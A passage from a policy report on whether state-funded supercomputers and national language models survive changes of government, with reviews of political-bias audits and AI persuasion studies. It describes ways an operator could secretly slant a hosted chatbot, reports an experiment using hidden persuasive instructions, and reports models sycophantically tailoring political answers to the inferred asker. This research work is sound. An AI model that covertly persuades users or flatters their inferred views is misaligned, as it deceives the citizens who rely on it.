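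Ministers said the previous government had announced projects without funding them, leaving Labour with billions of pounds of such commitments across every department. The Conservatives replied that the department's budget could have covered the machine. The two claims can be partly reconciled, because a government can announce a project and intend to pay for it without ever putting the money into a settled budget. Either way, the lesson for a sponsor is that an announcement does not bind anyone to fund a project.

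In June 2025 the same Labour government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh. In October 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had already adopted a new measure of government debt that left more room to borrow for investment. In January 2025 the government had also accepted the recommendations of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, including a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. Ministers now said the machine would bring growth and scientific advances in areas such as medicine, and called it a national asset for Scotland.

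Cost is the best explanation for Labour's suspension of the Edinburgh machine, and industrial policy explains its return. If Labour had wanted to erase a Conservative legacy, it would have had no reason to revive the project within ten months at nearly the same price. Isambard-AI was also a Conservative project, but its money had been committed and construction was under way, and Labour opened it in Bristol in July 2025 with some pride. Labour's large majority also makes it hard to believe that ministers hesitated because they expected to lose power soon.

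The episode supports a narrower claim, that a project is most vulnerable between its announcement and its first big contract. Reluctance to build can then arise without any hostility. A university that has spent £31 million on an empty building will be more cautious about the next offer, and so will a minister who remembers being accused of making unfunded promises.

The programme has since been through a change of prime minister, when Andy Burnham took over in 2026, and a change of department. Such reorganisations can slow a programme, because officials move, budgets have to be divided again and a new minister may have different priorities. Both changes took place under Labour, however, so they are evidence of continuity within one party and say little about how the programme would fare under another. A change of governing party would be a harder test, and it could come before the expansion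 ends in 2030, because the next general election is due before then. A new government could inherit a working machine in Edinburgh and an expansion only partly under contract. Judging by what happened in 2024, it would keep the machine and review the expansion closely.

### Shared machines in Europe

The EU and a group of member states created EuroHPC in 2018 as a joint body to buy supercomputers that few of them could afford alone. The motive was industrial. None of the world's ten most powerful computers was then in the EU, European researchers were processing data on machines abroad, and the European Commission wanted a domestic industry to supply the parts.

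EuroHPC owns its largest machines. The EU pays up to half of the cost of buying and running them, and the host country, sometimes with partners, pays the rest. For medium-sized machines, the EU pays up to 35 per cent of the purchase cost, and EuroHPC owns the machine jointly with the institution that houses it. Funders receive computing time roughly in proportion to what they pay, so a country that pays half of the cost of a large machine controls about half of its hours. Germany's JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre, cost about €500 million. EuroHPC paid half, and the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia divided the other half.

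These supercomputers have survived changes of government without much trouble. Italy won the right to host one, Leonardo, in June 2019, under a coalition of the Five Star Movement and the League. It opened in Bologna in November 2022, three governments later, under Giorgia Meloni. Germany won the right to host JUPITER under the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz, and the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz opened it in September 2025.

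Joint ownership may make a supercomputer harder to cancel. An Italian government that abandoned Leonardo would have broken an agreement with EuroHPC and lost the EU's half of the funding, whereas Labour could shelve the Edinburgh project on its own. But a project can also survive a change of government without joint ownership. In the United States, the federal government alone pays for the largest machines. The Department of Energy ordered the supercomputer El Capitan during Trump's first term and dedicated it in January 2025, in Biden's last days in office. Its main job is to simulate nuclear weapons, a purpose that both parties accept. Joint ownership may therefore matter most where parties agree less on the purpose, but this is untested in Europe because no government has yet tried to leave such an agreement.

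The protection is also temporary. EuroHPC can transfer a large machine to its host about five years after it starts work, and a national government then decides whether to keep paying for electricity and staff. The chips are old by then, so there is less to lose. Whether to replace the machine is the more important decision, and a replacement needs a new agreement and new national money. The AI gigafactories do not follow this model, since private consortia will own them.

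EuroHPC's members shared costs because the machines were expensive, and fear of a successor government does not appear to have shaped the programme. As a side effect, sharing costs gave members some protection from the effects of one another's elections. Cost sharing may make a programme more durable than a rule designed to keep opponents out, because parties can sign up without admitting that they distrust the next government.

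### New York and California

American states have tried on a smaller scale. Two of them, both governed by Democrats for well over a decade, took opposite courses.

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposed Empire AI in January 2024. It is a non-profit consortium of universities, including Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state and city university systems, with a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo. The state contributed about $275 million, and the universities and private donors more than $125 million. The first machine was running before the end of 2024. Hochul presented the project as a way to give academic researchers computing power that only large companies could afford, and to bring AI jobs to upstate New York.

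In 2024, California's legislature proposed a public computing cloud called CalCompute as part of SB 1047, a bill that also imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. AI companies fought the safety duties, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for reasons unrelated to public computing. CalCompute returned a year later in another safety bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed. The law creates a consortium to plan the cloud, which would preferably be housed within the University of California, but this part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it.

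Two explanations that fail elsewhere, industry opposition and electoral security, have some support here. Industry opposition did stop CalCompute the first time, but only because the cloud was in the same bill as regulation that companies disliked. NAIRR's sponsors would run the same risk if they put it in a package that overrides state laws. In both states the governing party rarely loses, which according to the formal models should make it willing to invest. New York did invest, but California's Democrats, who were at least as secure, built nothing while the state faced large budget deficits, so a safe majority was evidently not enough without the money.

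The states were probably not trying to protect themselves against a change of government in Washington, since Hochul announced Empire AI in the same month that the NSF opened the NAIRR pilot, a year before Trump returned to office. State ownership does offer that protection now, because a president cannot dismiss the board of a New York non-profit, but federal cuts can still take away its users' research grants.

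The form New York chose also affects what its next governor could do. Most of the state's money was a grant for construction and equipment, which a successor cannot easily recover once the consortium has spent it, and the universities have their own money in the project. A governor who lost interest could still refuse to pay for the next generation of chips. In California, the consortium's plan is due by 1 January 2027. Newsom cannot run for a third term, and his successor, who takes office three days later, will inherit a plan that they can accept or ignore, but no computer.

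## State-backed language models

As with a public supercomputer, a government that takes over a language model inherits its costs and users. It also inherits the model's answers on disputed subjects, which depend on the texts and examples the developers chose. How easily it can change those answers depends on who pays for the model, who employs the developers, who sets the rules for contested questions and what the developers have released. Switzerland and Spain gave the job of developing their models to public research institutions, South Korea to competing companies, and Chile to a national centre with partners across Latin America.

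### Apertus and the Swiss universities

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released it on 2 September 2025 (Allen, 2025, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*). It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its training text covers more than 1,000 languages.

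Most of the money comes indirectly from the Swiss state. The universities get most of their funding from the federal government, which parliament plans four years at a time, and ETH Zurich runs CSCS. Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the state, is a strategic partner. *Apertus*, the technical report by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), lists ten employers for the people involved. Most are Swiss universities, one is a law firm and none is a ministry.

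The developers of Apertus decide how it should treat contested questions. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, they have documented their alignment principles (the rules they want its answers to follow), along with the weights, training data, code and methods. A critic who thinks the answers lean one way can read the relevant rule and look for the cause in the training data. Users of the main private chatbots can read some of the companies' rules, but not the training data.

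A Swiss minister who disliked Apertus's answers would have no direct authority over the people who write its training examples. The federal government does appoint the presidents of the two universities behind the model, and it could let the project run out of money. But such an arrangement is easy to run in Switzerland, where the same four parties have shared the federal government for most of the period since 1959. Apertus also has not yet been through a federal election, and the next one is in October 2027.

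*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that after a year the model had more than four million downloads and some practical uses, but weaknesses on key tasks limited its appeal. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* describes a fine-tuned version that does in-house translation in Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton. Work like this gives a new government little reason to interfere. The developers have kept improving the model, and version 1.5 accepts images as well as text.

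State-backed language models still depend on outsiders. Thomas Schulthess, director of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), argues in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that Switzerland can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous, and the centre's main machine uses American chips. Apertus's developers also see little of how people use the model when it runs on other people's computers. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they agreed with the Swiss company Proton to receive voluntary feedback from its users.

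### ALIA and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center

Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced the ALIA language-model project in January 2025. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinates the project and trains the models on MareNostrum 5, one of Europe's shared supercomputers. Cominassi and Bani use ALIA as their example of what governments can build with public money.

The centre is a public consortium in which the Spanish government holds 60 per cent, the Catalan government 30 per cent and a Catalan university the rest. It opened in 2005 and has outlasted two changes of governing party in Madrid, in 2011 and 2018. A new Spanish government would have the largest say over it, but Catalonia elects its own government on a different calendar, which gives the centre a little of the protection that German broadcasters get from sixteen states. Shared ownership protects the centre better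 than it protects ALIA, because a ministry can stop funding one project while keeping the computers running.

The staff in Barcelona choose ALIA's texts and training examples, so in practice they make most of the decisions about disputed subjects. Even the list of languages is political. ALIA covers Spanish, Catalan, Valencian, Basque and Galician. Most linguists regard Valencian as a variety of Catalan, but some on the Valencian right insist that it is a separate language, so any label for the training text will draw objections. A government less interested in the regional languages could stop funding those parts and keep funding the Spanish ones.

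The centre releases the models under an open licence, so anyone can use and modify them. This matters because the project may soon have to survive a change of government. Sánchez announced ALIA during a parliamentary term that ends no later than the summer of 2027, and a successor from another party may find the project less attractive because of his personal link with it.

Scale is a separate problem. Tan and colleagues list publicly supported models for Swedish, Finnish, Norwegian and Italian, among other languages, and conclude that these efforts spread Europe's public computing too thinly for any of them to match the most advanced models. European developers now tend to build one model for many languages. The shortage of computing gives a finance minister a reason to refuse a national model regardless of who is likely to win the next election.

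### South Korea's change of president

South Korea's programme began under one party and grew under its rival. Choi Sang-mok, acting president in place of the impeached conservative Yoon Suk Yeol, promised a "World Best LLM" on 20 February 2025. His government said the Chinese model DeepSeek had opened a new phase of global competition, according to Asiae's *Selecting a 'National Representative AI Team' to Develop World-Class AI Models*. The government would pay for chips, data and staff, and companies would build the model.

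On 1 May the two main parties agreed on an extra budget for 2025 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Parties agree to pass nearly $10 billion extra budget for 2025*, 2025). It included 213.6 billion won for the model (Asiae, *AI Supplementary Budget of 1.9 Trillion Won Finalized*). Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the presidential election on 3 June. His government launched the contest that month under a new official name, though it was still widely known by the old one (MLex, *South Korea to pick teams soon to develop powerful national AI model*, 2025). Daum's *S. Korea kicks off national AI team competition for sovereign LLM* describes the contest as the first step towards Lee's own campaign pledge to make the country one of the world's top three in AI.

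| Date | Government | Decision | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Conservative caretakers, with opposition votes | Extra budget | 213.6 billion won |
| July 2025 | Lee Jae-myung | Contest for five places | About 240 billion won |
| August 2026 | Lee Jae-myung | Third stage, with three teams | 120 billion won for leased chips |
| October 2026 | Lee Jae-myung | Separate programme from March 2027 | 4.7 trillion won in equity |

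Besley and Persson's argument implies that a government likely to lose power should not build something its opponents could use, but Korea's conservatives went ahead with state support for AI. Both parties saw dependence on foreign AI as a danger, and in Besley and Persson's model, turnover matters least when parties agree in this way. The companies would also own what they built, so the next president would gain little control over the models' answers. Korea shows that state support for AI can survive a bitter change of government, but it is weaker evidence about whether a state-run chatbot would.

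Korea's national AI foundation model project works as a tournament. Nam (2025), in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, reported the choice of the first five teams. The government subsidises each team's chips, data and recruitment, assesses the models about every six months, and moves the losers' resources to the winners (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026, *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*). Contestants must release their technical components openly, and the four teams still competing in July 2026 all published their newest models.

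The companies decide how their models answer political questions. The government's influence comes through the contest marks, of which 40 per cent are for benchmarks and the rest depend on the judgement of experts (35) and users (25). In August 2026 the start-up Motif was eliminated although it had the best score on an international index of model ability, 47 against 31 for the LG team, which went through. Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, calculated that the conversion to contest marks shrank that 16-point lead to 4.

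The government said Motif's model was less usable, and there is no sign that politics affected the result. But a later government could reward models that, for example, supported its position on a territorial dispute, without giving any company an order. The ministry kept the judges' names secret when it chose the first teams, to prevent lobbying, but such secrecy would also make political pressure on the judges harder to notice.

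The programme's biggest problem was the speed of progress elsewhere. Its target was 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. mt.co.kr's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported that those models scored between 61 and 63 on the same index in August 2026, so a Korean model needed more than 57. The best of the three surviving teams had 37. Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) reported that by late September the government had spent about 200 billion won and was reviewing the whole project. Han Dong-hoon, a former conservative leader who now sits as an independent, wrote in reply that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began and that "what was lacking was our strategy" (quoted in Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

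The government kept the contest and added a much larger programme beside it. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 advanced chips and 800 billion would pay for training data, with private investors matching the state's money. The contest's two finalists are due in February 2027. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes academics who doubt that both programmes are needed. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said in an interview with 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, that he had not decided whether the finalists would get the support originally planned.

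The programme emerged from the election with slightly more money, and the same government that launched the contest later questioned it. This supports the critics' warning about obsolescence more than the fear of what a successor might do. The new programme may make a successor a greater concern because the state will take equity in return for its money. Whoever wins the presidential election due in 2030 would inherit those shares and any influence over the model that comes with them.

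### Latam-GPT and Chile's new government

Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, launched Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026, after his side had lost the election to the right-wing José Antonio Kast, who took over on 11 March. Boric said the open model would make the region a sovereign participant in the economy of the future, according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*, and its sponsors wanted to counter the bias of an industry centred on the United States.

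Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, CENIA, leads Latam-GPT with support from the science ministry. More than 30 institutions and 60 specialists took part, according to Marca Chile (2026). Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* describes the team's use of court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. The model's answers on contested questions therefore reflect both the choices of CENIA and its partners and the views in several countries' official texts. A new Chilean government could not easily change the other countries' contributions.

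Latam-GPT had about $550,000. Euronews' *What is Latam-GPT* (2026) says most of it came from the regional development bank CAF. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* instead puts CENIA's share at about $300,000 and CAF's at $250,000. Either way, a large part came from a lender that no single government controls. By comparison, Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif's model needed about $15 million of computing.

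The developers made the first version on Amazon's cloud. They planned to train later versions on a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile. The machine would cost close to $5 million and open in the first half of 2026, which could be before or after the handover. Any delay would have left the decision to Kast's ministers. The supercomputer was also a more tempting cut than the model because it would cost nine times as much.

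Kast's government has changed course on AI regulation. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), in August 2026 it prepared to replace the entire text of Boric's AI bill, which the new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called incongruous and too close to European law. Its intentions for Latam-GPT are much less clear, since a government can dislike its predecessor's rules and still want its technology. In October, *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) reported that Chile led a regional AI ranking for the fourth year, but that AI strategies were advancing faster than their funding. Chile can't yet be counted as a case of a new government either continuing or cutting support for its predecessor's model.

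These two handovers are a small sample, and both came very early. South Korea's government changed before anyone had chosen a team, and Chile's changed a month after the launch. Neither new government inherited a chatbot that millions of citizens used, so there was little for them to take control of.

### What open weights protect

A new government cannot recall downloaded copies of an open model, so volunteers or universities can put the files back online after the official site closes. A well-drafted open licence gives them the right to do so. But Tan and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models is explicitly revocable, so a state that built on such a model would have weaker protection than one that started from scratch.

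Once a government has released a model, a successor cannot destroy everything the money bought. Boric's government could be sure of this in February 2026 because it published the model while it still controlled the announcement. Outsiders can also compare the released version's answers with the official service's later ones, even if nobody recorded the service's earlier answers.

The protection that open weights offer weakens as a model ages. BLOOM, which an international group of volunteers trained on France's public supercomputer Jean Zay, is still available, but newer models have long since overtaken it. Tan and colleagues call weights on their own "inert", because most people also need someone to host the model, adapt it and connect it to other tools. Kan and colleagues imagine a business in 2028 that depends on open models and is stuck with 2027 capabilities because nobody has released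 a newer one. A successor government can cause this by not paying for updates.

If opponents take control of a state-backed model, what outsiders can do depends on what its developers have released. The weights let outsiders run and adapt the model. Apertus also provides its training data and code, so outsiders can check how it was made and build the next version themselves. Motif's $15 million suggests that a group of universities, or another country, could afford to continue a mid-range model. Competing with the leading laboratories would cost far more, as Korea's 4.7 trillion won shows.

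Publishing a model's weights does little to prevent misuse, because a hostile government can still run an altered version as the official service. It therefore reduces the risk of a wasted investment much more than the risk of a slanted public chatbot.

### Where a successor could alter a hosted model

Most citizens will use a model through a website or app rather than download it, and whoever runs that service can change the answers at several points.

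| What the operator changes | Rough time and means | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions sent with each question | Minutes, one employee | Different answers, or the text itself if the operator publishes it |
| Documents the service looks up before it answers | Hours or days | Missing or new sources, if the service cites them |
| The model's parameters, through fine-tuning | Days or weeks, a few engineers | A difference from the released weights, if the operator publishes the new ones |
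| The text used to train a new model | Months, a large computer | Changes in the published data |

The easiest way for a government to influence a state-backed model's answers is to change the instructions it runs under. A ministry could tell the service to describe the government's asylum policy as successful, or to send every question about a corruption inquiry to the government's press page. The released weights would stay the same, so the government could truthfully say that it had not touched the model.

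Fine-tuning means further training on chosen examples. An operator might write several thousand questions about tax and migration, along with its preferred answers, and adjust the model's parameters until it gives similar answers to questions that were not on the list. This leaves no written instruction in the model for a journalist to find. It can also change answers on subjects the operator didn't mean to affect.

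Changing the training text is slower and harder to aim. If a government removed one newspaper's archive, the effect would be spread over millions of answers, and other documents would still report much of the same news. But the result would be built into every later version, including the ones people download. Changing the documents a chatbot looks up is a faster way to use data politically. If a chatbot answers benefit questions from official pages, a ministry can change the answers by editing those pages. It often should do so because the rules have changed, so improper edits are hard to distinguish from ordinary maintenance.

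Outsiders would have trouble checking a state service for slant if it showed only its answers. Tan and colleagues note that researchers who test a company's model often cannot verify which version they are using, or whether the public gets the same one, and the same would apply to a state service. Several organisations can host Apertus, which gives it some protection because a slant in one service would stand out against the others. A single official chatbot would allow no such comparison unless its operator released the exact version in use and published its instructions.

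### Britain's shares in private firms

Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund buys stakes in private firms, so it does not give the state a language model of its own. A later government would inherit shares, but not a public chatbot it could slant or a training team it could replace.

Cost alone can't explain why Britain chose a fund over a public model. The fund is larger than the total public budget of the Korean tournament, which Kan and colleagues put at about $350 million, so Britain could have paid for a mid-range model. Ministers can reasonably defend the decision by pointing to Korea's experience since then, where a model that cost much less than the fund fell far behind within a year. The fund's investments could also earn money, which a free public model does not. Nothing in the fund's design suggests that ministers were worried about who would govern next, and a government worried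 about that might also have hesitated to buy shares.

Under this arrangement, a state that wants to offer citizens an AI service would have to license a private model, and the company could raise its price or withdraw access, as Alibaba did when it ended free access to its programming tool. The fund also does not stop a later government from setting up a biased chatbot.

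## Experiments and audits on politically slanted models

How much a party would gain from a slanted public chatbot depends on whether the slant changes people's opinions and whether opponents could prove it exists. Researchers have tested both since 2025, but only on private models and on chatbots they built themselves.

### Measuring neutrality

The oldest method is the questionnaire. A researcher asks the model whether it agrees with each statement in a fixed list, such as the 62 in the Political Compass Test, and places the result on a left-right scale. This is easy to run and repeat, but few people ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires.

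Paired prompts come closer to ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. A Claude model then grades whether the two answers are equally thorough. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it gave Claude standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. When GPT-5 graded a sample instead, it agreed with Claude's grades 92 per cent of the time.

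OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar test with about 500 questions. The grader checks for five faults, such as covering only one side or stating a political opinion as the model's own. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of bias. Most of the answers covered by that estimate were not about politics, so the figure is weak evidence about the ones that were.

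Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports on a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and, on average, saw Google's and DeepSeek's as close to neutral. Hall accepts that such ratings have a weakness, because people may not see an accurate answer as neutral.

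These methods can give different results for the same models. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put the questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models mostly agreed more with the left-wing parties than with the right. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote. One refused almost every time, and the other eight mostly agreed with the centre. Those eight models' average agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 points higher than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums.

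Part of the difference may come from the format, since the questionnaire allowed four answers and the referendums only two. The models may also have learned the referendum results during training, and a model that repeated them could look centrist. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 47 of the 48 referendums, including nearly all the close ones. Two other models, Grok and Mistral, voted no on 94 and 83 per cent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which suggests a bias against change that a left-right scale would miss.

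A public AI body that published only one of these scores would be easy to attack. A new government that wanted to replace the staff could commission whichever test made the inherited model look worst.

### How far current models lean

Most audits place current models left of centre, at least when the asker gives no clue about their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six leading models, and all six leaned left on every one. They then opened each request with a phrase identifying the asker as a conservative Republican. On 500 strongly partisan questions, this cut the share of answers closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' from 70–77 per cent to 14–43 per cent. Identifying the asker as a progressive Democrat shifted answers about an eighth as much, perhaps because they had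 little room to move further towards Democrats' views.

Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models usually lean left partly because they tailor their answers to the kind of person they infer is sending a political questionnaire. When asked what an anonymous asker wanted to hear, the models chose the answer Democrats prefer 75 per cent of the time. A public chatbot that tailored its answers in this way would give conservatives and progressives different answers without any minister interfering, and an inspector who always tested it in the same way would not notice.

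The size of the lean also depends on the test. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 14 languages. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but their scores changed with the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested models with the names of politicians, countries and companies instead of a questionnaire. Across 1.9 billion data points, models favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, and larger models were more biased. Researchers disagree about whether closed models lean further than open ones. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found closed models markedly more progressive on cultural questions, whereas Barmettler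 found no difference between the two groups on Smartvote.

According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), the *Washington Post* examined newer models' answers on about 29 sensitive issues and found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43 per cent of the time and both sides 47 per cent of the time. It never gave only right-leaning arguments. Anthropic's high scores for earlier Claude models are consistent with this finding, because its test measures whether a model helps both sides equally when they ask.

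Chinese models are the closest thing to evidence about government pressure, though the government regulates the private companies that build them rather than running the models itself. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compares them with foreign models and concludes that market conditions and technical limits cannot fully explain the differences, but it does not establish that regulation caused them. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models matching scenarios about two countries in international conflicts. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22 and 14 per cent of pairs, while no other model did so in more than 3 per cent.

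Because models start out leaning left, a right-wing successor government could move a public model far to the right and call the change a correction, with some evidence to support that claim. Regular outside testing could reveal the change but could not settle which version was neutral.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models that it neither owns nor regulates, by controlling the text they learn from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a large open collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, up to 24 per cent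 of documents matched. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking official addresses would remove few of them.

Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2, a small open model, on articles scripted by the Chinese state to see whether they would change its answers. After 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles the retrained model called it a democratic country. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

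Nobody outside the companies can repeat that experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the paired answers, which were unlabelled and translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time on questions about other subjects. The same pattern appeared when an automated judge compared answers from GPT-4o and two Claude models, and when the questions were ones that real users had typed.

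Waight and colleagues looked at 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. This comparison shows only a correlation, and the original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. A later check on co-author Solomon Messing's website, solomonmg, found that newer models complete from memory phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates.

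Small languages are more exposed to state media because there is less other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state media articles and found that such articles made up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. Many governments fund a national model because private models handle their language badly, so this problem may be worse for them.

Developers can filter a model's training text, but someone has to decide what to remove. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a European team filtered out Russian state propaganda and took extra care with subjects on which Russian law suppresses dissent.

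The findings also suggest that slant can pass from one public body to another. Hungary's public channels favoured Fidesz for about 16 years, and a Hungarian model trained on their archives would probably repeat some of that slant after Fidesz lost power. The new government would then inherit a model slanted toward its opponents, and would have a good reason to interfere with the training data.

### How much a chatbot can change opinions

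AI models are very persuasive when people agree to argue with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate a policy from 0 to 100. The participants then discussed it by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved their ratings about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did.

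| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, but false claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A slanted chatbot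 could therefore persuade people without good evidence for its side.

The effect also extended to donations in a separate test, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A government hoping to win votes this way would have to persuade people shortly before an election or do so repeatedly.

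These participants had agreed to spend 15 minutes discussing a policy, which few people do with a chatbot they use for recipes or tax forms. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a situation closer to a captured service. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

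Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw the subject mentioned, even though Velez and colleagues had tried to increase exposure by adding economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Low exposure was only part of the reason for the chatbot's limited persuasive effect, because users who had more conversations that mentioned basic income were no more persuaded. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

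Users of the slanted chatbot still rated it as slightly more biased than people with an unmodified chatbot rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it. They might have gone elsewhere, as left-leaning viewers of RAI's slanted channels did, if Velez and colleagues had not been paying them to stay.

### What a captured public chatbot could achieve

If a fifth of voters used an official chatbot and its hidden slant moved 1 per cent of them on an issue, the party in office would gain one voter in 500 on that issue. The gain would probably be smaller in a contest between parties, where opinions are firmer. Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect they found to that of a campaign advertisement and add that it could still matter in a close election. People who fear a successor's control of the chatbot usually assume a larger gain. Open argument persuades far more voters, but the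 opposition would hear about it within days.

The experiment tested covert persuasion in conditions unlike those of a public service. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's standing instructions, whereas an operator could also retrain the model. They studied one little-discussed policy and did not measure votes. Their participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. People also use a general chatbot for everything, but they would go to an official one with questions about benefits, taxes and immigration, so openings for partisan remarks could be much more common. An official label might make users more trusting or more suspicious, but neither experiment included one.

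The experiments also did not cover omissions. A chatbot that failed to mention the right to appeal against a benefit decision would harm people without changing their opinions, and one that left out a policy's failures could protect a minister without making an argument. Users would find these omissions harder to notice than the remarks about basic income.

Velez and colleagues think outside audits could catch covert persuasion, because it has to appear in a model's answers. Audits would more plausibly catch a slant large enough to win votes than an occasional omission. But the results from Törnberg and Schimmel imply that auditors would have to pose as citizens of many kinds.

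Incumbents' fears may not match these estimates. A minister who has read that AI beats champion debaters may refuse to build a chatbot that would have little effect on an election in practice.

### The "woke AI" order

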